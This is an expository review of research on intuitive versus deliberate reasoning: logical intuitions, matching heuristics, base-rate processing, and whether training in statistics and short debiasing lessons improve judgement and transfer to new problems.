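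De Neys admits that such experiments can never refute exclusivity completely, because a defender can always reply that the deadline left time to deliberate. He therefore also relies on the argument about the monitor, which is that people cannot notice a conflict between an intuitive answer and the rule's answer if only deliberation can produce the rule's answer.

In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey replies that this argument conflates generating an answer with selecting one. Even if both "boxer" and "engineer" come to mind intuitively, and the conflict between them makes a person deliberate, people who go with their intuition might always choose "boxer" and people who deliberate might always choose "engineer". De Neys's own model would still work in that case.

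Dewey accepts that the two-response results rule out a strict division between answers selected by intuition and answers selected by deliberation, because many people select the correct answer at once. She recommends the weaker claim that some answers are more likely to be selected by intuition and others by deliberation. Researchers need some claim of this kind because they have to classify judgments as intuitive or deliberate before they can compare them, for example in a brain scanner. Dewey suggests that answers are most likely to be intuitive when something makes the correct one less noticeable, and most likely to be deliberate when something makes it stand out.

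The figures from Bago and De Neys only modestly support the weaker claim. On base-rate problems, changes from wrong to right were about three times as common as changes from right to wrong, so deliberation favoured the rule's answer. On syllogisms, they were less than twice as common. Since 33% of first answers to base-rate problems were correct, compared with 40% of final answers, a correct answer is very weak evidence that the person had deliberated.

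### Logic or something that looks like it

A logical intuition is a fast answer that agrees with a logical or statistical rule and is reached without deliberation. The term covers both the claim that such answers exist, which the two-response results show fairly well, and the much more controversial claim that people produce them by applying the rule.

Some evidence for the second claim comes from experiments that ask people to ignore logic. In 2011, Handley, Newstead and Trippas asked people to judge whether a conclusion was believable, regardless of the premises. People were slower and made more mistakes when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity. In later work by Trippas and others, people liked valid conclusions more than invalid ones and rated them as physically brighter. These results suggest that people may process logic automatically, even when it is irrelevant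 to the judgment they are making.

People may instead be noticing repeated information, the possibility that Handley and others raised against De Neys. Consider two arguments:

- If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little. John is hungry. Therefore, he has eaten too little.
- If John is hungry, then he has eaten too much. John is hungry. Therefore, he has eaten too little.

Only the first argument is valid. But its conclusion also repeats a phrase from the premises, while the conclusion of the second contradicts one, so people could prefer the first just because its phrases match.

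To separate the two explanations, researchers need arguments that match but aren't valid. One example is "If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little. John has eaten too little. Therefore, he is hungry." The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because the first premise can be true even if John has eaten too little and isn't hungry. The table shows the four forms, with *p* and *q* standing for the two statements.

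| Argument | Does the conclusion follow? | Do the parts match? |
|---|---|---|
| If p then q; p; so q | Yes | Yes |
| If p then q; p; so not q | No, it must be false | No |
| If p then q; q; so p | No, but it may be true | Yes |
| If p then q; q; so not p | No, but it may be true | No |

If people are sensitive to logic when they judge believability, they should prefer the first form to the second but treat the third and fourth alike. If they rely on matching, they should also prefer the third to the fourth. Ghasemi and others ran this test in 2022 and found the pattern that matching predicts.

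Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, repeated the test and added a lesson in logic. Students judged some arguments by logic and others by believability, both before and after the lesson. Students who learn that the third form is invalid should stop accepting it when judging logic. Their preference for the third form over the fourth should also shrink when they judge believability if logic drives those judgments, but should change little if matching does.

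In the first experiment, with 202 students, the lesson was only moderately successful. Students got 67% of the questions right on a test at the end. When they judged logic, their preference for the third kind of argument over the fourth fell from 81 to 50 percentage points. When they judged believability, it fell from 46 to 37 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The second experiment, with 130 students, used only the four forms in the table, and the lesson covered all of them. Students who scored below 90% repeated the lesson up to twice. This time, the preference fell from 93 to 21 points when students judged logic, but did not fall when they judged believability.

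The lesson taught students to recognise an invalid argument, but it barely changed the judgments meant to reveal their logical intuitions. This is strong evidence that those judgments depend on matching, though perhaps not on matching alone. In the second experiment, the preference for matching arguments was 72 points when validity and matching went together and 55 points when only matching was present, so logic may account for part of the difference.

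Students might also have read "if" as "if and only if", which would make the third form valid. Ghasemi and colleagues think this unlikely because students accepted the first form more often than the third when judging logic. Defenders of logical intuition could more convincingly reply that a rule becomes automatic through years of practice, so a single lesson shouldn't be expected to change anyone's intuitions. Ghasemi and colleagues answer that the lesson was meant to remind students of rules they already knew, since people use "if" every day. But few people practice rejecting the third form much, and many accept it in ordinary conversation, so the defenders' argument is still somewhat persuasive.

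*Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes a different objection, which is that people may get conflict problems wrong because they misunderstand the question, not because they fail to override an intuition. If so, a person who answers correctly at once may simply have understood the question better.

### Group sizes and the larger number

Choosing the group with the larger number could explain fast answers to base-rate problems, but matching phrases cannot. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that this shortcut requires no understanding of Bayes' rule, because the person never combines the number with the description.

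Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, asked students in China to estimate the probability that a person belonged to one of two groups. For example, a "strong" person might come from a group of engineers and boxers. A cue told the students to answer either by belief, using only what they knew about such people, or by statistics, using only the group sizes.

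The default-interventionist view predicts that the stereotype will interfere with answers based on statistics, because it comes to mind first. The group sizes should not interfere with answers based on belief, because people would have to deliberate to take them into account. If people process group sizes intuitively, the group sizes should interfere with answers based on belief, just as the stereotype interferes with answers based on statistics.

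The table gives the average estimates in three experiments with 41 to 45 students each. The researchers reversed some of the estimates so that a higher number always means the student followed the cue more closely.

| Typical group sizes | Belief, no conflict | Belief, conflict | Statistics, no conflict | Statistics, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 995 and 5 | 84 | 65 | 82 | 57 |
| 700 and 300 | 70 | 61 | 64 | 54 |
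| 70 and 30 | 71 | 61 | 67 | 53 |

The group sizes interfered with belief in all three experiments, as the logical intuition account predicts. Students were also slower and less confident when the two kinds of information conflicted.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people process base rates intuitively, but their students had no deadline or memory task. Answers took about 6 to 8 seconds on average, including the time to enter a number. The argument depends on the assumption that judging by belief is fast and automatic, and six seconds is long enough to notice the group sizes deliberately and let them affect the estimate. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding time pressure in future studies.

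Students seem to have responded to the proportions of the two groups, not only to which number was larger. Someone who noticed only which number was larger should respond to 995 and 5 in the same way as to 700 and 300. But conflict lowered the estimates based on belief by about 19 points with the extreme group sizes, and by only 9 points with the moderate ones. The effect was also about 9 points for 70 and 30, although the difference between those two numbers is only a tenth as large as for 700 and 300. This comparison is rough, because different students took part in each experiment and the cue came at the start of each problem only in the first. A sense of proportion is still closer to understanding base rates than a preference for large numbers is, though well short of combining base rates correctly with a description.

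The dispute is further along for some rules than for others. For simple arguments with "if", most of what looked like logical intuition seems to come from matching. For base rates, people may quickly sense how much larger one group is, but nobody has yet shown that they also weigh this against the description without deliberating.

### One kind of process or two

This report has so far treated intuition and deliberation as two kinds of process, even if both can produce the same answer. In 2011, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer challenged this division, arguing that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and often the same ones. "Choose the larger group" is a rule whether a person applies it in a second or after a minute's thought, and so is "choose the group that the description fits".

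For Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, the main question is how people select a rule. The problem and the person's memory first narrow the rules that could apply. The person then selects one, depending on their available mental capacity and how well the rule seems to suit the situation. A slow judgment is not generally more accurate than a fast one, because accuracy depends on whether the rule fits the problem.

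This view makes sense of the disagreement about logical intuitions. Matching is also a rule, and it usually works because conclusions that repeat the premises are often valid. It fails on the arguments that Ghasemi and colleagues designed because those arguments separate matching from validity.

The strongest form of a single-process theory would say that one quantity, such as how convincing an argument seems, determines every judgment about it. If so, when people accept one argument more often than another under instructions to judge logic, they should not accept it less often under instructions to judge believability. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the data from both of their experiments violated this prediction, so a theory with a single quantity does not fit.

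That result is compatible with Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account, since they never claimed that people use the same rule for every question. A student who judges logic by the rules of the lesson and believability by matching has used two rules, as they would expect. The result also does not show that there are two systems, because two quantities could belong to one system. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that a single process might work if people applied a different standard of acceptance to each kind of judgment. De Neys regards this dispute as separate from his own, since his argument against exclusivity holds whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree.

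If Kruglanski and Gigerenzer are right, correcting an answer means replacing one rule with another. A person who first answers "boxer" because boxers are strong, and then "engineer" because there are 995 of them, has switched from a rule about resemblance to a rule about group size. Researchers can still count such changes, but they can't describe them as System 2 overruling System 1, and they have no reason to expect that the second rule will always be better.

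Kahneman's claim that statistical rules belong to System 2 would have to be dropped, but most of his explanation of errors would still hold. That explanation applies whether a rule comes to mind through effort or habit, and a rule that practice has made automatic is an extremely accessible one.

Deliberation would still matter for rules that take several steps, such as solving the equation in the bat-and-ball problem. The 17-year-olds in the French study improved when they had time to think, and that improvement stands even if they were using the same kinds of rules from the start.

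## Teaching the law of large numbers: what training changes

Making a rule automatic may take years of practice, but a short lesson could still help if it made people think of the rule more often. Whether it can depends on how people already reason. One view is that they reason about everyday matters with abstract rules that apply to any subject, and the other is that they have only separate habits for separate subjects. A sports fan, for example, might distrust a team's record after two games without having any general idea that small samples are unreliable.

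For much of the twentieth century, psychologists favoured the second view. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces this to Edward Thorndike, who found in the early 1900s that practice at one task did little to improve performance on similar ones. People who practised estimating the areas of rectangles, for example, gained little when the rectangles changed size and shape. Thorndike concluded that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities". Wason's four-card problem later seemed to support him, because people who failed it when it used vowels and even numbers solved it when it used envelopes and stamps.

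Nisbett and colleagues had shown that untrained people think statistically when chance is easy to see, but this finding fits both views. Fong and colleagues saw that teaching could test between them. If people have an abstract rule about samples, a lesson that never mentions everyday life should improve their reasoning about everything from lotteries to friendships. If they have only habits tied to particular subjects, such a lesson should do little, and examples from one subject should help only with that subject.

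### The gumball lesson

Experiment 1 involved 347 people from suburban New Jersey, 229 of them adults and 118 high school students. They came in small groups, and the researchers chose at random what each group would receive:

- 68 people had no lesson.
- 73 read one sentence stating the law of large numbers and another saying that a large opinion poll is more likely to be accurate than a small one.
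- 69 had a lesson on the rule.
- 69 studied three worked examples.
- 68 had the lesson on the rule and then the examples.

The lesson on the rule began with four pages about populations and samples, illustrated only with gumballs. The experimenter then drew samples from a glass urn in which 70% of the gumballs were blue and 30% red. There were four samples of one gumball, four of four and four of 25, and the experimenter kept track on a blackboard of how far each one was from the true proportions. For a random sample of *n* gumballs, the typical distance is

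√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

which is about 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25. With so few draws, the larger samples could have turned out worse, but luckily they came closer in every session.

The worked examples all dealt with objectively measurable matters. Each solution identified the sample and the population, explained how the law of large numbers connected them, and drew a conclusion.

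Everyone then had 80 minutes to write answers to 18 problems, 15 of which called for the law of large numbers. In one problem, Keith stops at a Nevada petrol station with two slot machines. An old man who has played them for years tells him that the left one gives an even chance of winning and the right one is fixed so that players usually lose. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, loses on the left and wins on the right, and concludes that the old man has it backwards.

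The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3. An answer with no statistical idea, such as that the old man may have been deceiving Keith, scored 1. A poor statistical answer scored 2. For example, one person wrote that Keith and the old man had each had better luck on a different machine, which mentions luck but misses that the old man had played far more. A good statistical answer, which scored 3, pointed out that Keith was judging from a handful of plays and the old man from years of them. When four people scored the same 300 answers, they agreed exactly on 86%. One of them then scored all the answers without knowing who had received which lesson.

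The table shows how often people gave a statistical answer of either kind and what share of those answers were good. The last column is the product of the two figures.

| Lesson | Statistical answers | Share of these that were good | Good answers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence reminder | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
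| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

Each lesson worked, and people who had both gave more statistical answers than people who had only one. The reminder made no detectable difference. Good answers rose from 23% to 46%, but even the best-trained group gave a poor or nonstatistical answer more than half the time.

### Thinking of the rule and using it well

Each problem dealt with obvious chance, an objective matter such as sports results, or a subjective matter such as whether a student will like a college. Across all five groups, people gave statistical answers to 75% of the problems about obvious chance, 48% of the objective ones and 33% of the subjective ones. The share of those statistical answers that were good varied much less, at 63%, 53% and 55%, and chance could explain the differences.

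Fong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing that the rule applies. Only 18% of answers to the subjective problems were both statistical and good (33% × 55%). That figure would have been 21% if people had used the rule as well as they did when chance was obvious, but thought of it no more often. It would have been 41% if they had thought of it as often as they did when chance was obvious, but used it no better.

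The quality figures cover only people who gave a statistical answer, and someone who thinks of sample size when choosing a college may be unusually good at statistics. If so, the figures make the rule look easier to apply to subjective problems than it is for most people. A nonstatistical answer also doesn't prove that the rule never came to mind, because a person may think of it and silently decide that personal taste matters more.

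The lessons made students mention chance more often and improved their explanations. The cue in the restaurant problem, a pencil dropped on the menu, made untrained students mention chance much more often, but their explanations were no better.

### Transfer between subjects

The worked examples covered only objective matters, yet people who studied only those examples improved about as much on problems about slot machines and colleges as on problems about sport. The gumball lesson, which dealt with no everyday subject, also helped with all three kinds of problem. The trained rule therefore seemed to transfer completely to problems unlike those in the training.

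Experiment 2 tested this more directly with 166 students at the University of Michigan. Some had no lesson, and the rest had the gumball lesson followed by worked examples of only one kind.

| Worked examples | Statistical answers | Share of these that were good |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 53% | 47% |
| Obvious chance | 72% | 70% |
| Objective matters | 81% | 70% |
| Subjective matters | 79% | 66% |

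The groups showed no tendency to do best on problems like their own examples, as they should have if the students had learned separate habits. Students trained on examples in which chance was obvious were less likely to think statistically about problems of that kind than students trained on the other two kinds of example. Perhaps examples in which chance is obvious give people little practice in looking for it.

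The gumball lesson could explain some of this transfer, since all three trained groups had it. The group in Experiment 1 that studied only examples therefore provides better evidence that people can draw a general rule from particular cases. Fong and colleagues also warn that their three kinds of problem were very broad. Teaching people specific ways to compare events in sport, or to judge personality traits, might have helped more with those subjects than with others.

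### Using the rule where it does not belong

The lesson could also have produced more statistical answers by leading people to complain about sample size in every problem. Fong and colleagues checked for this with seven problems in which that complaint would be wrong.

In one problem, a tax auditor selects 4,000 returns at random and finds that arithmetic errors favour taxpayers about as often as they favour the government. Her boss thinks people overlook errors in their own favour, and says a much larger sample would prove it. But a random sample of 4,000 usually estimates a percentage to within about 1.5 points, so the boss has little reason to expect a different result from more returns. In another problem, a brewery tests 300 cases of new bottles just after its mechanics have tuned the bottling machine. The test is flawed because the tuning made jams less likely whatever the bottles were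 like.

On three of the seven problems, fewer than 2% of people wrongly objected to the sample size. On the brewery problem about 10% did, with or without a lesson. Training increased these objections only on the remaining three problems, which included the auditor's sample. On those, about 16% of trained people objected, compared with 10% of untrained people. People who had only the gumball lesson were more likely to reject the auditor's sample than people who had studied the examples, one of which included a sample large enough to trust.

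People who overuse the law of large numbers seem to have a weak grasp of it. In one problem, a scout watches a basketball player in two games. The scout concludes from many plays that the player has excellent skills, and from a single bad moment that he performs badly under pressure. Among people who said there was too little evidence to judge the player's skills, none gave a good statistical answer about the bad moment. Among the rest, 16% of the statistical answers were good.

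Overuse was more common among the students in Experiment 2, but this was true of the untrained students too. The lessons did much more good than harm, at least on these problems.

### Teaching or only reminding

People without a lesson already gave statistical answers to 42% of the problems, so the lessons did not introduce an entirely new idea. They may have refined a rule that people understood only roughly, or, since the test followed immediately, they may just have reminded people of it.

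Fong and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the lessons did more than remind people. The one-sentence reminder had no effect, and a reminder should make statistical answers more common but not better, whereas the lessons also improved their quality. Both reasons have some force, but one sentence is a much weaker reminder than a 25-minute session. People who have just read about samples and populations can also state explicitly an idea they would otherwise leave vague. Since an answer had to be explicit to count as good, part of the improvement may have been in how well people explained their ideas.

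A stronger test would put time between the lesson and the questions and give people no hint that the two are connected. Experiment 4 came close to this. The researchers randomly selected men from the class list of an introductory statistics course with more than 600 students. They telephoned half of them in the first week of the semester and half in the last, and interviewed 193. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sports and began with real opinion questions. None of the students voiced suspicion.

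One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A typical nonstatistical answer is that the player stops trying so hard. The statistical answer is regression to the mean, since the winner probably had an exceptionally good year, even for him. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end.

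Another question asked why the best batting average is about .450 after two weeks of the season, when nobody has ever finished a season that high. A batting average is the proportion of a player's official turns at bat that produce a hit. A player whose true average is .300 has about a one in 80 chance of averaging .460 or more over 50 turns, so among a few hundred players someone will probably do it. Over 500 turns, the chance is practically zero. The proportion of answers that were statistical rose from 50% to 70%, and the share of these that were good rose from 24% to 50%.

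The course made no difference to answers on two other questions. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five, and the other asked for criticism of a large study of marriage and athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues say they cannot explain this. The squash result is striking because the players in Kahneman and Tversky's informal survey accepted the same principle as soon as they heard it.

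The telephone survey largely rules out the idea that people think statistically only because they have just had a lesson. It is weaker evidence that the statistics course caused the improvement. The researchers did not call students taking other courses, so a semester at university or more exposure to sports commentary might also have had some effect.

In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one subject, then tested them on that subject or another one, either immediately or two weeks later. People tested immediately did about equally well on both subjects. Those tested after two weeks did just as well on the subject they had studied but worse on the other, although still better than untrained people. The trained people seemed to have remembered the rule itself, not just the details of the examples.

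Immediate testing had therefore made transfer look more complete than it was. The accessibility account can explain why. Just after a lesson, the rule is recent enough to come to mind whatever the subject of the problem. Two weeks later, something in the problem has to remind people of it, and a familiar subject does this better than an unfamiliar one.

In *Statistical Reasoning*, a comment on these experiments, Ploger and Wilson (1991) accept that the improvement was statistically significant but point out that most of the college students still did not apply their training to the problems. Similarly, in the telephone survey, 63% of students still explained the rookie's decline without any statistical idea after a full course in statistics.

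### Linda after a lesson on sets

Agnoli and Krantz (1989), in *Suppressing natural heuristics by formal instruction*, tried to teach people to avoid the conjunction error, the mistake people make in the Linda problem. Their lesson explained the logic of sets with Venn diagrams, in which overlapping circles stand for groups and the overlap for their shared members. Trained people made the error on about 44% of Linda-like problems, compared with about 73% for untrained people.

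Kahneman cites this result as evidence that training can make statistical rules more accessible. But Truong (2022), in *Transfer Success on the Linda Problem*, points out that Agnoli and Krantz had told people to apply what they learned. That instruction is a strong cue. According to Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006), people reason with an abstract rule only if they recognise that it applies and have the mental resources and motivation to use it. People who have just been told to use a rule don't need to recognise for themselves that it applies.

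Truong therefore separated the lesson from the instruction to apply it in an online experiment, and analysed the answers of 453 young adults. One group read a passage about the 1920s instead of the lesson. A second got the lesson with no indication of its purpose. A third was told beforehand that the lesson would be relevant later, and saw a prompt to apply it just before the Linda problem. Several unrelated tasks came between the lesson and the problem, which was one of a series of reasoning questions. Half of the people who got the lesson had a version with diagrams and half had text alone, which made no clear difference.

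| Group | People who made the conjunction error |
|---|---|
| No lesson | 84% |
| Lesson, no prompt | 59% to 65% |
| Lesson and prompt | 41% to 44% |

Across both versions, the lesson alone raised correct answers from 16% to about 38%, and adding the prompts raised them to about 58%. So roughly half of the improvement appeared without any prompt. The lesson made little difference to most of the unrelated questions, which suggests that it did not simply make people more careful.

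These results show that teaching people a rule and cueing them to use it are separate steps. Many people who had the lesson could evidently use it but did not think of it unprompted. Even with the prompts, more than two in five still made the error, so some had not understood the lesson or could not bring themselves to rank Linda as it required. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because most people finished the session within an hour.

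### Two years of graduate school

A lesson lasting less than an hour can have only a limited effect. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the evidence that would most weaken this defense. The best answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size.

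Psychology students improved greatly on questions about statistics and research methods, and medical students improved substantially. Law and chemistry students showed no reliable change. General verbal reasoning improved only slightly, and by similar amounts in all four fields, so the psychology students had not just become better at taking tests. Practice with the questions doesn't explain the gains either, because 129 other medical students who took the test twice, about six weeks apart, did no better the second time.

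Lehman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each field teaches. Psychologists learn statistics and use it in their research. Medical students learn how often tests give false results and have to decide whether a test is worth its cost for a particular patient. Chemists deal mainly with causes that always have the same effect, so they have little need to allow for chance.

A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year students with third-year students. It separated psychologists in social science areas, such as personality and clinical psychology, from those in natural science areas, such as physiology. The table gives average scores on the statistical and methodological questions, adjusted for admission test results.

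| Field | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social science areas | 41% | 64% |
| Psychology, natural science areas | 47% | 36% |
| Chemistry | 29% | 34% |

Only the rise among social science psychologists is too large to attribute to chance. Lehman and colleagues suggest that both branches of psychology teach the rules formally, but the social science branch gives students far more practice in applying them to everyday events. If so, recognizing where a rule applies takes practice as well as knowledge of the rule. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one university and only 17 students in the natural science areas.

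Students also choose their own fields, and those drawn to psychology might have improved more than chemists whatever they studied. The test also made the rule easier to notice. The police chief question lists the correct answer among its options, as does a version of the batting average question, where one option is that a high early average may be a lucky fluke. Students in the telephone survey, by contrast, had to think of luck themselves.

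### Rules people already half know

At Michigan, students of law, medicine and psychology also got better at problems with the same structure as Wason's four cards. In one, a health official at Manila airport must check that everyone entering the Philippines has been inoculated against cholera. One side of each passenger's form shows whether they are entering or only changing planes, and the other side lists their inoculations. The official needs to turn over the form marked "entering" and the one that lists only typhoid.

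Law schools do not teach formal logic, but they give students a lot of practice with permissions and obligations, which lead to the same answer. Lehman and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Patricia Cheng and others in which a brief lesson on obligations improved people's performance on such problems, but neither an intensive lesson on "if" nor a whole course in logic did.

Lehman and colleagues propose that teaching works best for rules people have already partly worked out from experience, such as how to judge causes or generalise from cases. On this view, the law of large numbers is easy to teach because everyone has met many situations in which more evidence was better than less, whereas few people have had any use for the formal logic of "if". Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987), in *Teaching reasoning*, are also optimistic that even brief formal training can improve everyday reasoning.

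The evidence fits the proposal, partly because Fong and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that almost nobody solves without training. Even on their subjective problems, untrained people gave statistical answers slightly more than 20% of the time. The researchers warn that short lessons may not help with harder problems, where people have no rough version of the answer for a lesson to improve.

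## Short debiasing lessons and semester courses: size, transfer and duration

A lesson on the law of large numbers teaches a general rule and leaves people to notice where it applies. Psychologists have also tried explaining one puzzle at a time, such as the bat-and-ball problem, in a few minutes. They call both kinds of training debiasing. People who improve after such a lesson may have benefited from the explanation or only from practising the puzzle, so it is useful to know first how much people improve with practice alone.

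### Practice and feedback without an explanation

In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem with different objects and numbers, mixed with 50 no-conflict versions and ten simple addition problems. Participants used the two-response procedure, with five seconds for the first answer. They received no explanation of the solution and no feedback on whether they were right.

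After about an hour, most people were still making the same mistake. Of the 62 people, 38 (61%) gave mostly wrong answers from start to finish, even when they had time to think. Another 14 (23%) gave a correct final answer to the first problem and usually answered correctly after that. Only 10 (16%) began with wrong answers and then worked out the solution, always before the 20th problem.

Most of those ten reached the right answer just once after deliberating, and from then on usually gave it as their first answer too. Repetition did not seem to make the others more doubtful. If anything, the extra time they spent on conflict problems shrank over the session.

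Telling people whether they are right adds little. In two studies reported in *You're wrong!* (Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys, 2020), people solved 15 standard (conflict) problems and 15 no-conflict versions in three blocks, and half of them received feedback on their answers in the middle block. On average, feedback had no detectable effect beyond that of repetition. The few people who improved consistently had slowed down more on conflict problems before the feedback began, and they thought for longer after learning that they had made a mistake.

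This is consistent with Meyer and Frederick's finding that telling people the answer was not 10 cents raised accuracy, because those people could use the hint on the problem in front of them. The next version of a problem has different numbers, so for feedback to help with it, people must also work out why they were wrong.

### Explaining the bat-and-ball problem

Boissin and colleagues supplied the missing explanation. They told people that the ball costs 5 cents and that many people wrongly think it costs 10, then checked each answer by adding up the two prices. They gave no equation, no advice to halve the first answer and no comment on how the person had done. The training took less than five minutes.

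The researchers tested the lesson in two experiments, with 84 people in the first and 90 in the second after excluding those who already knew the puzzle's answer. The trained group read an explanation after each practice problem, while the control group solved the same problems without explanations. There were two practice problems in the first experiment and three in the second. Before and after this session, everyone solved other versions of the puzzle in the two-response procedure. They had to type their answers, so they could not recognise the right one in a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to conflict problems.

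| | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, trained | 11% | 41% | 14% | 48% |
| Experiment 1, control | 12% | 23% | 17% | 27% |
| Experiment 2, trained | 8% | 54% | 15% | 63% |
| Experiment 2, control | 5% | 11% | 6% | 12% |

The lesson improved first answers about as much as final ones. In the second experiment, trained people were right both times on 52% of the later conflict problems and corrected a wrong first answer on only 10%. So the lesson mostly changed people's first answers, and did much less to help them correct a wrong one.

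Boissin and colleagues argue that the lesson reminded people to use steps they had practised for years at school, since they could hardly have learned algebra from scratch in five minutes. This explanation fits the accessibility account, though researchers still dispute what a correct first answer reflects.

The lesson also seems to have made some people doubt wrong answers they still gave. In the second experiment, before the lesson, people in the training group who got conflict problems wrong were about 5 points less confident in their first answers to those problems than in their first answers to no-conflict problems. After the lesson, the difference was 30 points, compared with 12 in the control group. The first experiment found no reliable change of this kind.

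Two months later, 34 of the 47 trained people from the second experiment took the test again. Their first answers were right 6% of the time before the lesson, 58% just after it and 40% on the retest. Their final answers were right 12%, 66% and 52% of the time, so they kept most of the benefit on both measures. Before training, these 34 had done no better than the whole trained group, so the lasting benefit is not explained by initially weaker people dropping out. A second lesson raised their first answers to 70% correct and their final answers to 75%.

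### A rule, a shortcut or one solved puzzle

People could solve every new version of the puzzle by halving the first number that comes to mind, without understanding why this works. To check for this, the second experiment included problems with an extra ball. For example, a bat and two balls cost $2.60 in total, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls combined. How much does one ball cost? The tempting answer is 60 cents. Halving it gives 30 cents, which is the price of both balls, so one ball costs 15 cents.

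Among trained people, correct first answers to these problems rose from 6% to 28% and correct final answers from 15% to 42%. In the control group, both rose from about 6% to 13% or 14%. So some people had learned more than just halving their answer. But the trained group improved only about half as much on these problems as on the ordinary version. The extra division may have been too much for some people. Others may have learned only the shortcut, but Boissin and colleagues found that halving became more common mainly among people who had not improved on the ordinary version, which counts against this explanation.

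The lesson did not help with other trick questions, such as the puzzle about overtaking the runner in second place. Another was how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if four carpenters make four chairs in four hours. (The answer is four hours, since each carpenter makes one chair in that time.) Trained and untrained people improved by similar small amounts on these questions and on simple arithmetic problems with no tempting answer.

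Boissin and colleagues suggest giving people a series of short lessons, each on one problem. This could help with mistakes that recur in a recognisable form, such as misreading a medical test. It is less promising for everyday decisions, which rarely resemble the example in a lesson so closely.

### The same approach with base rates and conjunctions

In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to base-rate and conjunction problems in four studies. Franiatte and colleagues then combined these problems with bat-and-ball problems in a session of about an hour for 147 French speakers. The 70 people in the trained group read three explanations for each kind of problem, while the 77 in the control group solved the same problems without explanations.

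Averaged over the three kinds of conflict problem, correct first answers rose from 38% to 83% in the trained group and from 33% to 39% in the control group. Correct final answers rose from 52% to 84% in the trained group and from 43% to 44% in the control group. An English-language study with the same tasks had found gains of similar size, so the effect does not depend on the original wording. However, the 147 French volunteers were an unusual group, as 92% had a university degree and 65% said they had seen the bat-and-ball problem before. Excluding those who had seen the problem did not change the conclusions.

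Trained people still solved about 90% of the no-conflict problems, so they had not simply learned to reject whatever came to mind first. But other shortcuts would work on both conflict and no-conflict problems. Choosing the larger group always gives the expected answer to the base-rate problems. One conjunction problem described Kadin, who has studied astronomy and likes science fiction, and asked which description was most probable: "a longshoreman", "a longshoreman and a stargazer", "an Oscar winner" or "a longshoreman and an equestrian". The researchers counted either single description as correct, because choosing one avoids the conjunction error. Someone who had learned never to choose an answer containing "and" would therefore have scored full marks.

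That shortcut would fail outside the test, because a stranger is much more likely to own a coat and a phone than an Oscar. The conjunction rule applies only when a combination is compared with one of its own parts, and these problems do not show how many people understood this.

The benefits can last, and repeating the lesson increases them. *Boosting debiasing* (2024) describes two studies that tested English speakers on the same three kinds of problem. In the first, 120 adults had two training sessions within a week. Most solved the problems correctly after one session, often with their first answer, and nearly everyone had benefited after the second. The other study added a third session two months later, and the effects had persisted.

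### Games, videos and an unannounced test

Other researchers have tried to teach strategies that apply to many kinds of problem. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested training for six biases that matter in intelligence analysis. One experiment dealt with three:

- the bias blind spot, or thinking oneself less biased than other people
- confirmation bias, or looking for and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes
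- the fundamental attribution error, or explaining behaviour by a person's character and overlooking their situation

The other experiment covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself.

Some participants watched a 30-minute video that defined three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. Others played a computer game for about an hour, making decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each level, they received feedback on their decisions and did practice problems. The games also taught formal rules, including the conjunction rule and the law of large numbers.

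Immediately after training, the games had reduced the biases by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not used. Morewedge (2019), in *Evidence That Training Can Improve Decision Making*, reports that the laboratory experiments had 1,076 participants. The games reduced the biases more than the videos did, but they also lasted twice as long, so feedback and practice may not fully explain the difference.

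A harder test is whether people use the training when nothing reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered the game about the first three biases to graduate business students in Paris. The students also solved a business case in one of their regular classes. The course outline did not announce the case, different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody mentioned a connection. Some students played the game before working on the case, while others had signed up for a later session.

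In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and decided whether to compete or withdraw. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engine had failed, and another showed the temperatures at which it had not. Anyone who compared the graphs would see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Students who looked only at the failures could easily conclude that temperature did not matter.

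Of the 108 untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained students. That is a reduction of 13 percentage points, or about 19%, although the paper's abstract reports 29%.

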